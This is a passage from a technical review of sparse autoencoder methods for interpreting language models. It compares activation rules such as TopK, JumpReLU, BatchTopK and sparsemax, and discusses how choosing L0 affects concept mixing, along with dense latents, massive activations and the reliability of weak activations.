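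In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate 768 latents from TopK and ReLU SAEs by how clear a pattern it saw in each latent's 20 strongest contexts. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two types, although the TopK SAEs had an L0 of about 50 and the ReLU SAEs about 150. Because the ratings use only the strongest examples, they can miss a benefit from removing weak activations, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

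### Changing the number of active latents after training

To check whether keeping more activations steadily improves the reconstruction, Gao and colleagues trained with one value of k and tested with another. The error fell as they kept more latents, up to slightly more than the training k, and then rose substantially. In training, the decoder never had to use the lower-ranked latents together with the others. The weak pre-activations that a TopK SAE computes are therefore poor estimates of how strongly the remaining concepts are present.

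They also replaced the fixed count with a fixed threshold at test time, so the number of active latents could vary between tokens. When the average L0 was below the training k, the two rules gave the same error at the same average L0. Above k, the threshold gave a higher error than the count.

A training change called Multi-TopK removed both problems. It adds the reconstruction error at 4k active latents, weighted by one eighth, to the error at k. An SAE trained this way worked over the whole range of L0 values, whether a count or a threshold selected the active latents, but its reconstruction at k itself was slightly worse. Training this way therefore makes sense for anyone who expects to use the weaker activations later.

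### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent i a threshold θᵢ:

fᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. A latent's activation depends only on its own pre-activation. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained these SAEs at Google DeepMind with a penalty on the number of active latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · L0

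The difficulty is that this loss gives no gradient for the threshold. At a single token, moving θᵢ slightly changes nothing unless the pre-activation happens to lie between the old and new values. Over millions of tokens, however, a few pre-activations always lie there, so the average loss does change smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

slope = (average of Iᵢ where pᵢ = θᵢ, minus λ) × (density of pᵢ at θᵢ)

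Iᵢ measures how much the squared error grows when the latent drops out at a token where its pre-activation is right at the threshold. Dropping it reduces the penalty by λ. The density measures how often pre-activations fall close to the threshold. If dropping these borderline activations increases the squared error by less than λ on average, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold; if the increase is larger, training lowers it.

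Training estimates the slope from the tokens in each batch whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold. The program uses the exact step function to compute activations but substitutes an artificial slope inside the window to compute gradients, a technique called a straight-through estimator. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a window 0.001 wide, with activation vectors scaled to an average squared length of 1. Too wide a window biases the estimate, while too narrow a window contains so few tokens that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE does not become sparse.

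The earlier example with the token "Canada" needed a threshold of 0.2 for "starts with C" and 0.8 for "legal language". Training with a single penalty of λ = 0.04 could produce both thresholds. Suppose every pre-activation of "starts with C" is accurate. Keeping a value of θ then lowers the squared error by θ², which equals the penalty when θ = 0.2.

For "legal language", suppose that a share g of the pre-activations near the threshold θ are accurate and the rest are interference. Keeping one of these values lowers the squared error by θ² if it is accurate and raises it by θ² if it is interference, so the average reduction in error is (2g − 1)θ². If most low values are interference, training keeps raising the threshold, and it stops at 0.8 if g passes about 53% there.

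The example also shows that a trained threshold can discard accurate values. A pre-activation of 0.15 for "starts with C" would be correct in every case, but keeping it would reduce the squared error by only 0.0225, less than the penalty of 0.04. An analyst checking whether the concept was present would prefer to keep it.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with about 131,000 latents at three layers of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, replacing the model's activations with JumpReLU reconstructions raised its loss less than using Gated reconstructions, and about as much as using TopK reconstructions or slightly less. Five human raters, who saw examples from each latent's full range of activations, found latents from all three kinds of SAE similarly interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active at over 10% of tokens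 than Gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary.

### Gemma Scope and its successor

Google DeepMind chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, its open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, because JumpReLU had performed slightly better than the alternatives and let the number of active latents vary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting versions with different L0 values. Training the collection took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

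Tests by Lieberum and colleagues show that how much a reconstruction error raises the language model's loss depends on where it occurs. They trained SAEs on the main activation vector and on the outputs of the two kinds of sublayer that add to it. The share of variance left unexplained was roughly similar in all three places, but replacing the main vector with its reconstruction raised the loss more. They suggest that this is because all earlier layers communicate with later ones through the main vector, while a single sublayer contributes only a small part of it.

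The learned thresholds are hard to compare between layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) plots them for Gemma 2 2B, and they seem to increase with depth. Part of the increase may come from activation vectors having larger norms in later layers, since the released SAEs work on unscaled vectors. A cut-off chosen for one layer therefore needs checking before it is used in another.

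McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the collection to Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They kept JumpReLU but replaced the penalty on L0 with one on its distance from a target T:

penalty = λ(2/T)(L0 − T)²

With this penalty, the researcher can choose the L0 for JumpReLU, as with TopK. As written, the penalty applies to each token's L0, so it also discourages L0 from varying between tokens. Target L0s for single-layer SAEs ranged from 10 to 150. In SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, a higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on automated interpretability scores. A further penalty on frequently active latents could eliminate all latents active at more than 10% of tokens.

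### BatchTopK and the single threshold

TopK activates k latents at every token, however little information the activation vector contains. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and suggested constraining the average number of active latents per token instead. BatchTopK does this by keeping the n × k largest activations in a batch of n tokens. One SAE from Bussmann and colleagues used a single latent at some tokens, and many of these tokens were the marker that opens a text, where there is little to describe.

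In the earlier table with a budget of three, the smallest kept value was 0.8. If it was 0.7 and 0.6 in two other batches, the single threshold used after training would be the average of the three, 0.7. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes BatchTopK this way.

Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed vectors more accurately than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also reconstructed them more accurately than JumpReLU. But on Gemma 2 2B, substituting the BatchTopK reconstruction harmed the model's predictions less than substituting the JumpReLU one only at an L0 of 16. At 32 and 64, the JumpReLU reconstruction did less harm. A more accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't always preserve the model's predictions better.

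He et al. made a similar switch for the 256 SAEs of Llama Scope, which cover every layer of Llama-3.1 8B. They trained with TopK and then set a threshold that activates k latents on average. Their reason was that under TopK a latent can stay inactive merely because others are more strongly active. With a threshold, the L0 depends on the text. It rose from 50 to 55 on passages of 8,192 tokens, eight times as long as those used in training, and the reconstruction error rose by 12%.

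BatchTopK applies one threshold to every latent, which can be too high for some and too low for others, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who argue that many SAEs are trained with too low an L0, compared these thresholds in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. The BatchTopK threshold was much higher and, as expected, fell as L0 rose. The JumpReLU thresholds rose with L0, perhaps to offset a rise in the encoder's constants, and also became more varied. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this variety helps JumpReLU at high L0 because each latent's threshold can move close to its best value.

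### Six pre-activations under each rule

The table below extends the "Canada" example to six latents. The last column gives each latent's threshold in brackets. The table uses the same pre-activations for every rule to make the rules easier to compare, although SAEs trained with different rules would produce different pre-activations.

| Latent | Concept present? | Pre-activation | ReLU | ReLU after subtracting 0.8 | TopK, k = 3 | One threshold of 0.8 | JumpReLU |
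|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| country | yes | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 (0.8) |
| North America | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 (0.8) |
| legal language | no | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 (0.8) |
| noun | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 (0.5) |
| starts with C | yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 (0.2) |
| inside a quotation | no | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0.8) |

ReLU keeps all four concepts that are present, along with the false positive for "legal language". A ReLU SAE can remove the false positive by lowering the constants in its encoder, but this reduces the other values too. Subtracting 0.8 from each value makes "country" look six times as strong as "North America" instead of twice as strong.

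TopK keeps "legal language" because it has the third-highest score. Raising k to 5 would add "starts with C" but still keep "legal language". The single threshold removes "legal language" but also loses "noun" and "starts with C". JumpReLU classifies all six latents correctly, but only because the thresholds in this example suit them.

The rules also differ at less informative tokens. If the three highest pre-activations at "the" were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, TopK would keep all three and the single threshold would keep none.

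### Letting each token set its own threshold

By the second Gemma Scope release, its developers had lost some interest in new activation rules. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about researching new SAE architectures than about applying SAEs, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has deprioritized fundamental research on such tools. Recent gains have often been small. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares JumpReLU with a new design initialized from it, using Gemma 2 2B. The two scored almost the same on most measures at L0 values from about 20 to 160.

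Other groups have changed what the rule can keep. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, use sparsemax, which computes a new threshold τ for every input:

fᵢ = max(pᵢ − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the activations add up to 1

The number of active latents then depends on how close the scores are. Scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 give τ ≈ 0.57, and all three latents stay active, at about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. For the six pre-activations in the table, τ is 1.0 and only "country" is active. Any latent that scores at least 1 below the highest is inactive, even if its score would count as strong at another token.

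Sparsemax needs neither a chosen k nor a sparsity penalty. However, it makes each latent's activation depend on the other latents again, which He and colleagues had used a threshold to avoid. The activations always add up to 1, so they give only relative strengths. If "country" were the only active concept, its activation would be 1 whether its score was 2 or 4.

Wang and colleagues report lower reconstruction error with sparsemax than with ReLU, JumpReLU, Gated, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. With 12,288 latents on GPT-2 small, the normalized error was 0.004, against 0.010 for TopK, the next best. These numbers are hard to interpret because the TopK error went from 0.014 to 0.059, 0.010 and 0.055 as the dictionary repeatedly doubled in size, although larger dictionaries should generally do better. The results table also omits L0 values, so sparsemax may have had more active latents. Some of the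 improvement could also come from changes to the encoder and decoder, which share one set of concept vectors.

### Keeping strong negative scores

Every rule in the table sets the score of −0.9 for "inside a quotation" to zero, although it is larger in magnitude than three of the positive scores. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that keeps strongly negative scores by setting only the scores between a negative and a positive threshold to zero. With thresholds at −0.8 and 0.8, "inside a quotation" would be active with a negative value.

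A sign-aware SAE could use one latent to represent both ends of a scale, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", where an ordinary SAE needs two. To test this, Wieciech and colleagues compared sign-aware SAEs with 16,384 latents against Gated SAEs with 32,768, at three places in each of two language models. The share of variance explained differed by at most 0.025, and in three of the six cases the smaller SAE did as well or better at every L0 compared. The smaller SAE also had far fewer dead latents, with a share 35 to 82 percentage points lower at an L0 of 64.

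When Wieciech and colleagues gave the sign-aware SAE the full 32,768 latents, its reconstruction sometimes collapsed at one place in one model. They prevented this by starting with smaller thresholds and resetting the thresholds of dead latents.

In a blinded check, pairs of opposites that a person could name were rare, both in the sign-aware SAEs and in the others tested, so the savings do not seem to come mainly from such pairs. So a strongly negative score for "inside a quotation" does not mean "outside a quotation", and may indicate an unrelated concept that shares the direction. Still, changing the sign of one latent pushed the model's output in opposite directions, while pairs of supposedly opposite ordinary latents did not. Discarding all negative values can therefore remove information that affects the output, even if nobody can name it.

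### How interpretable the strongest latents are

Except for the sign-aware SAE, all of these rules favour the highest scores, but Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found a slight tendency for stronger latents to be harder to interpret across more than 600 SAEs. They ranked latents by dominance, the average share of a token's total activation that a latent accounts for. To test interpretability, they had a language model read an explanation of each latent and try to order three passages by how strongly they activated it, a task where guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

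For the most dominant quarter of latents, the model got the order right 61.8% of the time, versus 64.1% for the rest. The gap was about 5 points for TopK and 6 for BatchTopK. JumpReLU and Gated SAEs showed no significant gap, though Zhang and Wang caution that this might be because the ones they tested had high L0 values. The dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates elsewhere in the dictionary.

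SAEs with a lower L0 tended to concentrate more of their activation in a few dominant latents. Zhang and Wang ask whether stricter sparsity separates concepts more finely or mostly suppresses the weaker latents, leaving the dominant ones with a larger share of the activation.

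## What happens when too few concepts may be active

Dropping weak activations from a trained dictionary loses detail but doesn't change what the remaining latents represent. Imposing a limit on the number of active latents during training can also change what they represent, because the encoder and decoder adapt to the limit.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that if L0 is lower than the number of concepts present, training mixes several concepts into each latent. But researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, where a lower value makes the description shorter and the reconstruction less accurate.

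### A model with five concepts

Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real language model, so the experiments used artificial activation vectors built from known concepts. The smallest model had five concepts with directions at right angles, each present in 40% of the vectors. Each vector therefore contained two concepts on average, and this average is called the true L0. One concept, A, tended to occur together with each of the other four (a correlation of 0.4), and those four were otherwise unrelated.

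A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 recovered all five concept directions. A second SAE was trained at an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents. It started from the correct directions, so an unlucky starting point could not explain any errors. When concept A tended to occur with the other four, training still tilted their latents towards A, though not towards each other. When A tended to be absent if the others were present, those latents picked up a negative component of A. When there was no correlation, they kept their correct directions.

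The mixing increased as the correlation got stronger and as L0 fell further below its true value. When L0 was below 1.7, only 15% under the true value, the latents hardly resembled the concepts.

Negative mixing could be common in language models, since most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". Steering a model by adding this latent's direction would also subtract "Harry Potter". The negative of a concept's direction need not correspond to any concept. They suspect such mixtures help explain why steering with SAE latents often gives disappointing results.

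A larger model had 50 concepts with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 11, the SAE again recovered every concept. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some concepts but still had many correct latents. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed concepts, and the latents for the most frequent concepts were the worst.

### Why the mixed dictionary has a lower error

Suppose "country" is present alone at 40% of tokens and together with "North America" at another 40%. Neither is present at the remaining 20%. Each concept has strength 1 when present, and their directions are at right angles. The SAE has two latents but may activate only one per token. The first two rows of the table come from a worked example by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, and the third extends it.

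| Dictionary | Squared error, "country" alone | Squared error, both present | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: "country" and "North America" | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| "country" latent tilted towards "North America", in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| One latent for "country", one for the two combined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct dictionary has to leave out one concept whenever both are present. Tilting the "country" latent makes it slightly wrong at "France" but much better at "Canada". The third dictionary makes no errors, but its "country" latent is inactive at "Canada" because the combined latent scores higher there, so an analyst using the "country" latent to find countries would miss every one in North America.

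Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved a general version. Take a TopK SAE with the correct directions and tilt latent i slightly towards concept j, by an amount ε. To a first approximation, the average squared error changes by

−2ε × P × (average of mᵢmⱼ)

P is the probability that the SAE keeps latent i and drops latent j even though concept j is present, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two concepts in those cases. The error that the tilt adds at other tokens grows only with ε², so a small enough tilt always lowers the total error. In the example, a tilt of 0.1 lowers it from 0.40 to 0.32. So whenever some tokens have more than k concepts present, training moves away from the correct dictionary, even if it starts there.

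The proof does not explain all the experimental results. Because both strengths are positive, it predicts only positive mixing, including some between uncorrelated concepts. The difference probably comes from the constant offsets, which the proof leaves out. An offset can supply the average contribution of the concepts that the SAE drops. The offset then adds some of A even where A is absent, and a latent active mostly in those places can lower the error by subtracting some of A.

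In the 50-concept model, the trained dictionary had an average squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cut the correct dictionary's activations to the same L0, its error was 4.88. The correct dictionary reconstructs the vectors much less accurately, but each of its latents still stands for one concept.

Raising the limit later does not fully correct the latents learned when it was too low. One SAE was trained with an L0 that started at 2 and rose gradually to the correct value of 11, and it ended with many wrong latents. Another, whose L0 started at 20 and came down to 11, learned the right ones. It is therefore safer to start with L0 too high and lower it.

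### Ranking SAEs by reconstruction

Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower error at the same L0. In the 50-concept model, the correct dictionary has a higher error than one that mixes concepts when L0 is below 11, so a training method that found exactly the right concepts would look worse. The comparisons of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU by reconstruction may mislead for the same reason wherever L0 was below the number of concepts present.

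A larger test also showed that better reconstruction does not guarantee a better match to the true concepts. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 768-dimensional vectors from 16,384 known concepts, with an average of 34 present in each vector, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the vectors best but matched the true concepts poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the vector on their own, reconstructed poorly but matched the concepts best.

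In the best of these SAEs, the latents reached an F1 score of only about 0.88 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labelled vectors. Raising L0 made the latents miss fewer occurrences of their concepts but give more false alarms.

### Estimating a suitable L0 for a real model

Without known concepts, one has to look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents have absorbed part of the same concept, their directions should be more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the decoder similarity:

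c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the latents' decoder directions. If two otherwise unrelated latents have each absorbed the same extra concept with weight 0.3, the cosine between them is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The absolute value keeps positive and negative mixing from cancelling out.

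In the 50-concept model, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. This also roughly held when the concepts had to share 40 dimensions, so that their directions overlapped. With only 25 latents for the 50 concepts, c was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent concepts present at once. A smaller dictionary therefore needs a lower L0.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many L0 values. As an independent check, they tested on more than 100 tasks how well classifiers could predict labels from a few latents. In both models, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the classifiers did best just above that point.

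For Llama, c had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, c stayed nearly flat over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the bend where the curve starts to rise instead of the lowest point. This rule is looser than the one based on the toy model. At layer 12 of Gemma, c was lowest near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

Most public SAEs have a much lower L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 values reported for SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and found that most were below 100. The earlier Gemma Scope and Llama Scope examples have L0 values of 72 and 50. The storage figures give little reason to keep L0 that low.

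A single L0 can also be too low for some latents and too high for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked at the dot products between activation vectors and decoder directions, which should cluster tightly around zero if latents are clean. At an L0 of 750, most clustered more tightly than at 200, but a separate group had large values. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had started to mix concepts. JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK on the classification tasks at high L0, which fits their suggestion that giving each latent its own threshold helps there.

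They recommend c mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values, especially ones that are too low, and advise using it alongside other tests. At high L0, it did not fully agree with the classification results. They think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labelled tests may not exist. Adjusting L0 during training to minimize c worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

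The evidence on real models is also limited to a few layers of two small models, and all of it assumes that concepts are single directions. The toy experiments show that a low L0 can corrupt a dictionary, but the figure of 200 is an estimate for these particular dictionaries.

### What a higher L0 costs

Other experiments found drawbacks to raising L0 within the range that most public SAEs use. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. For rare latents (active in 0.5% to 5% of cases), the average rate fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so an SAE chosen for low error would have had less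 stable latents.

They traced the losses to activations close to the cutoff. At k = 128, the lowest score kept and the highest score rejected differed by less than 0.01 in 54% of cases, compared with 10% at k = 32. When the gap is that small, a slight change in wording can swap one latent for another. Among active latents, 94.1% of those nearest the cutoff dropped out when the text was paraphrased, but only 0.6% of those farthest above it did.

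Some of this decline may occur because raising k adds weak activations to the average. A stricter SAE would have left these at zero, and they are the most likely to disappear. The result therefore does not show that strong activations become less reliable. Rare latents may also respond to particular words, in which case they should switch off when the words change.

Huang and colleagues reduced the instability without lowering k. They added a training objective that pushes the latents active on the original text above the closest competing latents on the paraphrase. This raised the stability of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, while reconstruction changed little.

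Individual latents may also be harder to interpret at a higher L0. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports tests of BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and k from 10 to 160. The share of latents whose description predicted their activations declined as k grew, for both standard SAEs and a new design.

These findings are compatible with those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, since a higher L0 can give cleaner directions while also adding activations that are unstable or hard to explain. It may therefore make sense to train at a high L0 and ignore the activations nearest the cutoff when reading the code. This discards some evidence but doesn't change what the latents mean. Huang and colleagues did not test this combination.

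### Latents that are active at many tokens

When we allow only a few concepts to be active at each token, we assume that each concept is rare. Yet many SAEs contain latents that are active at more than 10% of tokens, called dense latents. "Dense" here means frequently active, whereas a dense vector is one with few zeros. Some researchers have treated dense latents as a fault of training.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied why some SAE latents are dense, meaning active on a large share of tokens. They took the dense latents of an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed from the activation vectors all the directions these latents span, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents as before.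 The frequent activity therefore reflects something in the model's vectors.

Most of the latents active at over 30% of tokens came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Each pair seems to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. A sign-aware SAE could in principle represent that quantity with a single latent.

Sun and colleagues identified the role of some dense latents:

- In early layers, some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. This is relevant to nearly every prediction, for example when the next token might be a full stop.
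- In middle layers, some pairs seem to follow the current topic, whatever it is. One pair separated casino facts from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.
- In the last layer, some raise or lower the probability of all tokens that start with a given letter. One pair affects how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

They also checked whether some of these latents affect the output. For the topic-tracking pairs, they pushed the activation vector towards one member of a pair and used a language model to judge the continuation. The continuation usually matched what that latent had marked earlier in the same text. The judgement was "unclear" in 53% to 80% of cases when the continuation was compared with examples from other texts, but in only 2% to 5% when the examples came from the same text. The latent's meaning appears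 to depend on the context, so a fixed label would be misleading.

Dense latents make up a sizeable share of the latents active at an average token. A latent active at 10% of tokens adds 0.1 to the average L0. In the last layer, 21 of the letter latents were dense, and they made up 20% of all dense latents, which implies about 105 in total. Together, these add more than 10 to the average L0. If the average L0 is 50, that leaves fewer than 40 active latents per token, on average, for everything else.

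Gemma Scope 2 reports that a penalty can remove dense latents, but the signals they represented remain in the model. The SAE must then leave those signals in the reconstruction error or spread them over other latents. The toy experiments make the second outcome plausible, because a frequent concept that correlates with many others is easily absorbed into their latents.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They think some of the rest may be noisy combinations of sparse concepts. Even the meaningful ones may not each correspond to a single quantity in the model, because latents that are so often active together can represent the same information in many different combinations.

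### Tokens with massive activations

The first token of a text and a few others pose a more extreme problem because language models produce massive activations there, meaning that a few entries of the activation vector are far larger than the rest. These entries are so large that most of the variation among all activation vectors lies along one direction, the first principal component. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, often attend to the tokens with massive activations.

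Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on the middle layers of ten language models. This direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They counted how many of the 64 slots went to latents at least partly aligned with it:

| Model | Tokens with massive activations | Slots used for aligned latents at those tokens | At other tokens |
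|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 63.1 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | 62.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | 63.2 | 26.9 |

The paper counts a latent as aligned if its cosine is at least 0.1, which is a low bar, so these latents may carry other information too. Still, most of the code at such a token consists of 63 latents that describe a single direction.

An SAE can represent the direction with one latent that points along it. Two latents at equal angles on either side work just as well if the SAE activates them equally, because their sideways components cancel, and larger groups can do the same. TopK does not penalize extra latents as long as no more than k are active, so training does not favor the single-latent solution. Adding a small L1 penalty, which TopK SAEs normally omit, led GPT-2's SAEs to more consistent solutions with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction.

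The resulting latents differ from one training run to the next. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. Removing one of these latents upsets the cancellation, so the latent looks important even though the group as a whole could have been built differently. A large effect on the model's output is therefore weak evidence that such a latent stands for a concept.

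Massive activations also inflate reconstruction scores. If a share w of the variance lies along the main direction and the SAE reproduces that part almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the variance in all other directions is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total variance. This factor is about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

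One response is to let the number of active latents vary. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates the text's complexity from the activation vector and sets k accordingly. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns to predict k for each input and applies a penalty when the expected number of active latents exceeds a budget. This could help at tokens where many concepts are present, but at a token with massive activations, the SAE may use the extra latents for the same direction.

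Delisle and Tan instead remove the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction as one separate number. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error in the other directions by 34%, and substituting the reconstruction for the original vector did 44% less damage to the model's predictions. In the other models, the error fell by 1% to 5%. Most of the improvement does not come from the extra number. When they reduced k to 63 to compensate for it, Qwen kept 99% of the gain, and three other models kept 68% to 80%.

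In GPT-2, 84% of the reduction in error came from ordinary tokens, although the slots had been filling up at only 1.4% of them. The latents that had been rebuilding the main direction could now represent other things throughout the text.

Some SAEs avoid most of the problem. The two Gemma 2 models in the study had less extreme activations, and their most important latents recurred in 87% and 92% of comparisons between runs. Among public SAE collections, the reported error was close to the error outside the main direction for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and about half of it for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope, the reported error was about a hundredth of the error outside the main direction when the test included tokens with massive activations. Qwen Scope's developers had excluded such tokens from training, and the two errors were nearly equal when the test excluded them too.

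## Whether weak activations are evidence that a concept is present

A weak activation is evidence for a concept if it is more common where the concept is present than where it is absent. It can still be a poor way to detect the concept, because most concepts are absent from most tokens, and so even a low rate of false activations can produce more false activations than true ones. Researchers have measured both effects by comparing activations with labels, first for single latents and later for whole texts and images.

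### Reading a latent at every strength

People usually interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) noted in *Towards Monosemanticity* that this can mislead, because many individual neurons seem to stand for one thing in their strongest examples but respond to several unrelated things at lower strengths. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on a single-layer language model and examined the latents at all activation strengths. Their SAE used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, so it kept small values that a TopK or JumpReLU SAE might have removed.

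One latent responded to Arabic script, which a program can recognize from the characters. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens at which the latent was active. That share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5.

Three quarters of the weakest activations were therefore false alarms, but a weak activation is still strong evidence that a token is in Arabic script. Without information from the latent, the odds of Arabic script are about 1 to 770. They rise to 1 to 3 if the latent is barely active, and to 49 to 1 if its activation is above 5. These are increases of about 250 times and 38,000 times. Someone who wants most detections to be correct should ignore weak activations, but they are worth keeping for estimating how likely Arabic script is.

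Some apparent false alarms come from errors in the labels. For a latent that responded to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues labeled text with a program that accepted only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. At low strengths, the latent was often active where the program found no DNA. But when they checked random examples from several activation levels, the latent's activation was correct in all but two of the disagreements. In one case, the program had rejected a sequence because it contained a space. In another, the latent was active on the punctuation that introduces a sequence, and switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

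Other false alarms seem to depend on the particular model and SAE. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start and fitted a second SAE to it. The second SAE also had an Arabic latent, which was more specific than the first at activations between 0 and 1.

To test more latents, they divided each one's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals. One of the researchers rated examples from 412 intervals without knowing which came from latents and which from neurons. Examples from a latent's higher intervals fit its overall interpretation better than examples from its lower ones.

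Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent's weak activations could be less reliable than its strong ones if its direction is slightly wrong. Suppose two unrelated concepts have directions at right angles, and a latent points mostly along its own concept but has a cosine of 0.3 with the other. At strength 2, its own concept alone produces an activation of about 1.9, while the other alone produces 0.6. Activations caused by the wrong concept are therefore mostly at the low end of the latent's range.

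Simple programs cannot recognize most concepts in a larger model, so Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3 Opus in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to judge how well texts matched the descriptions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, which represented the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The strongest activations all matched the descriptions closely, and the match got worse as the activations weakened. Templeton and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to interpret, so a typical latent's activations might match its description less well.

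The weak activations were often related to the concept. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent for mechanics' instructions about which holes to pass parts through. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations:

- The model may use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence that the concept is present.
- The latent may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas.
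- The SAE may not have separated the concepts cleanly, or overlapping directions may interfere.
- The description may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows mainly at low strengths.

Removing weak activations with a threshold loses nothing if they are interference, but if they mark related ideas, it narrows the latent from "San Francisco landmarks, especially the bridge" to "the bridge". The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations, which all predict a poorer match at low strengths. Templeton and colleagues did not expect very weak activations to mean much. They had seen that rounding small values to zero could make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

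Both studies looked mainly at what is present when a latent is active. It is harder to measure how often a latent is weak or inactive when its concept is present. For example, the Arabic latent was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic latent was active. An activation of zero can therefore mean that another latent represents that part of the concept.

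### Small activations and the angle between vectors

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, give a geometric reason for ignoring weak activations. A latent's pre-activation can be written as

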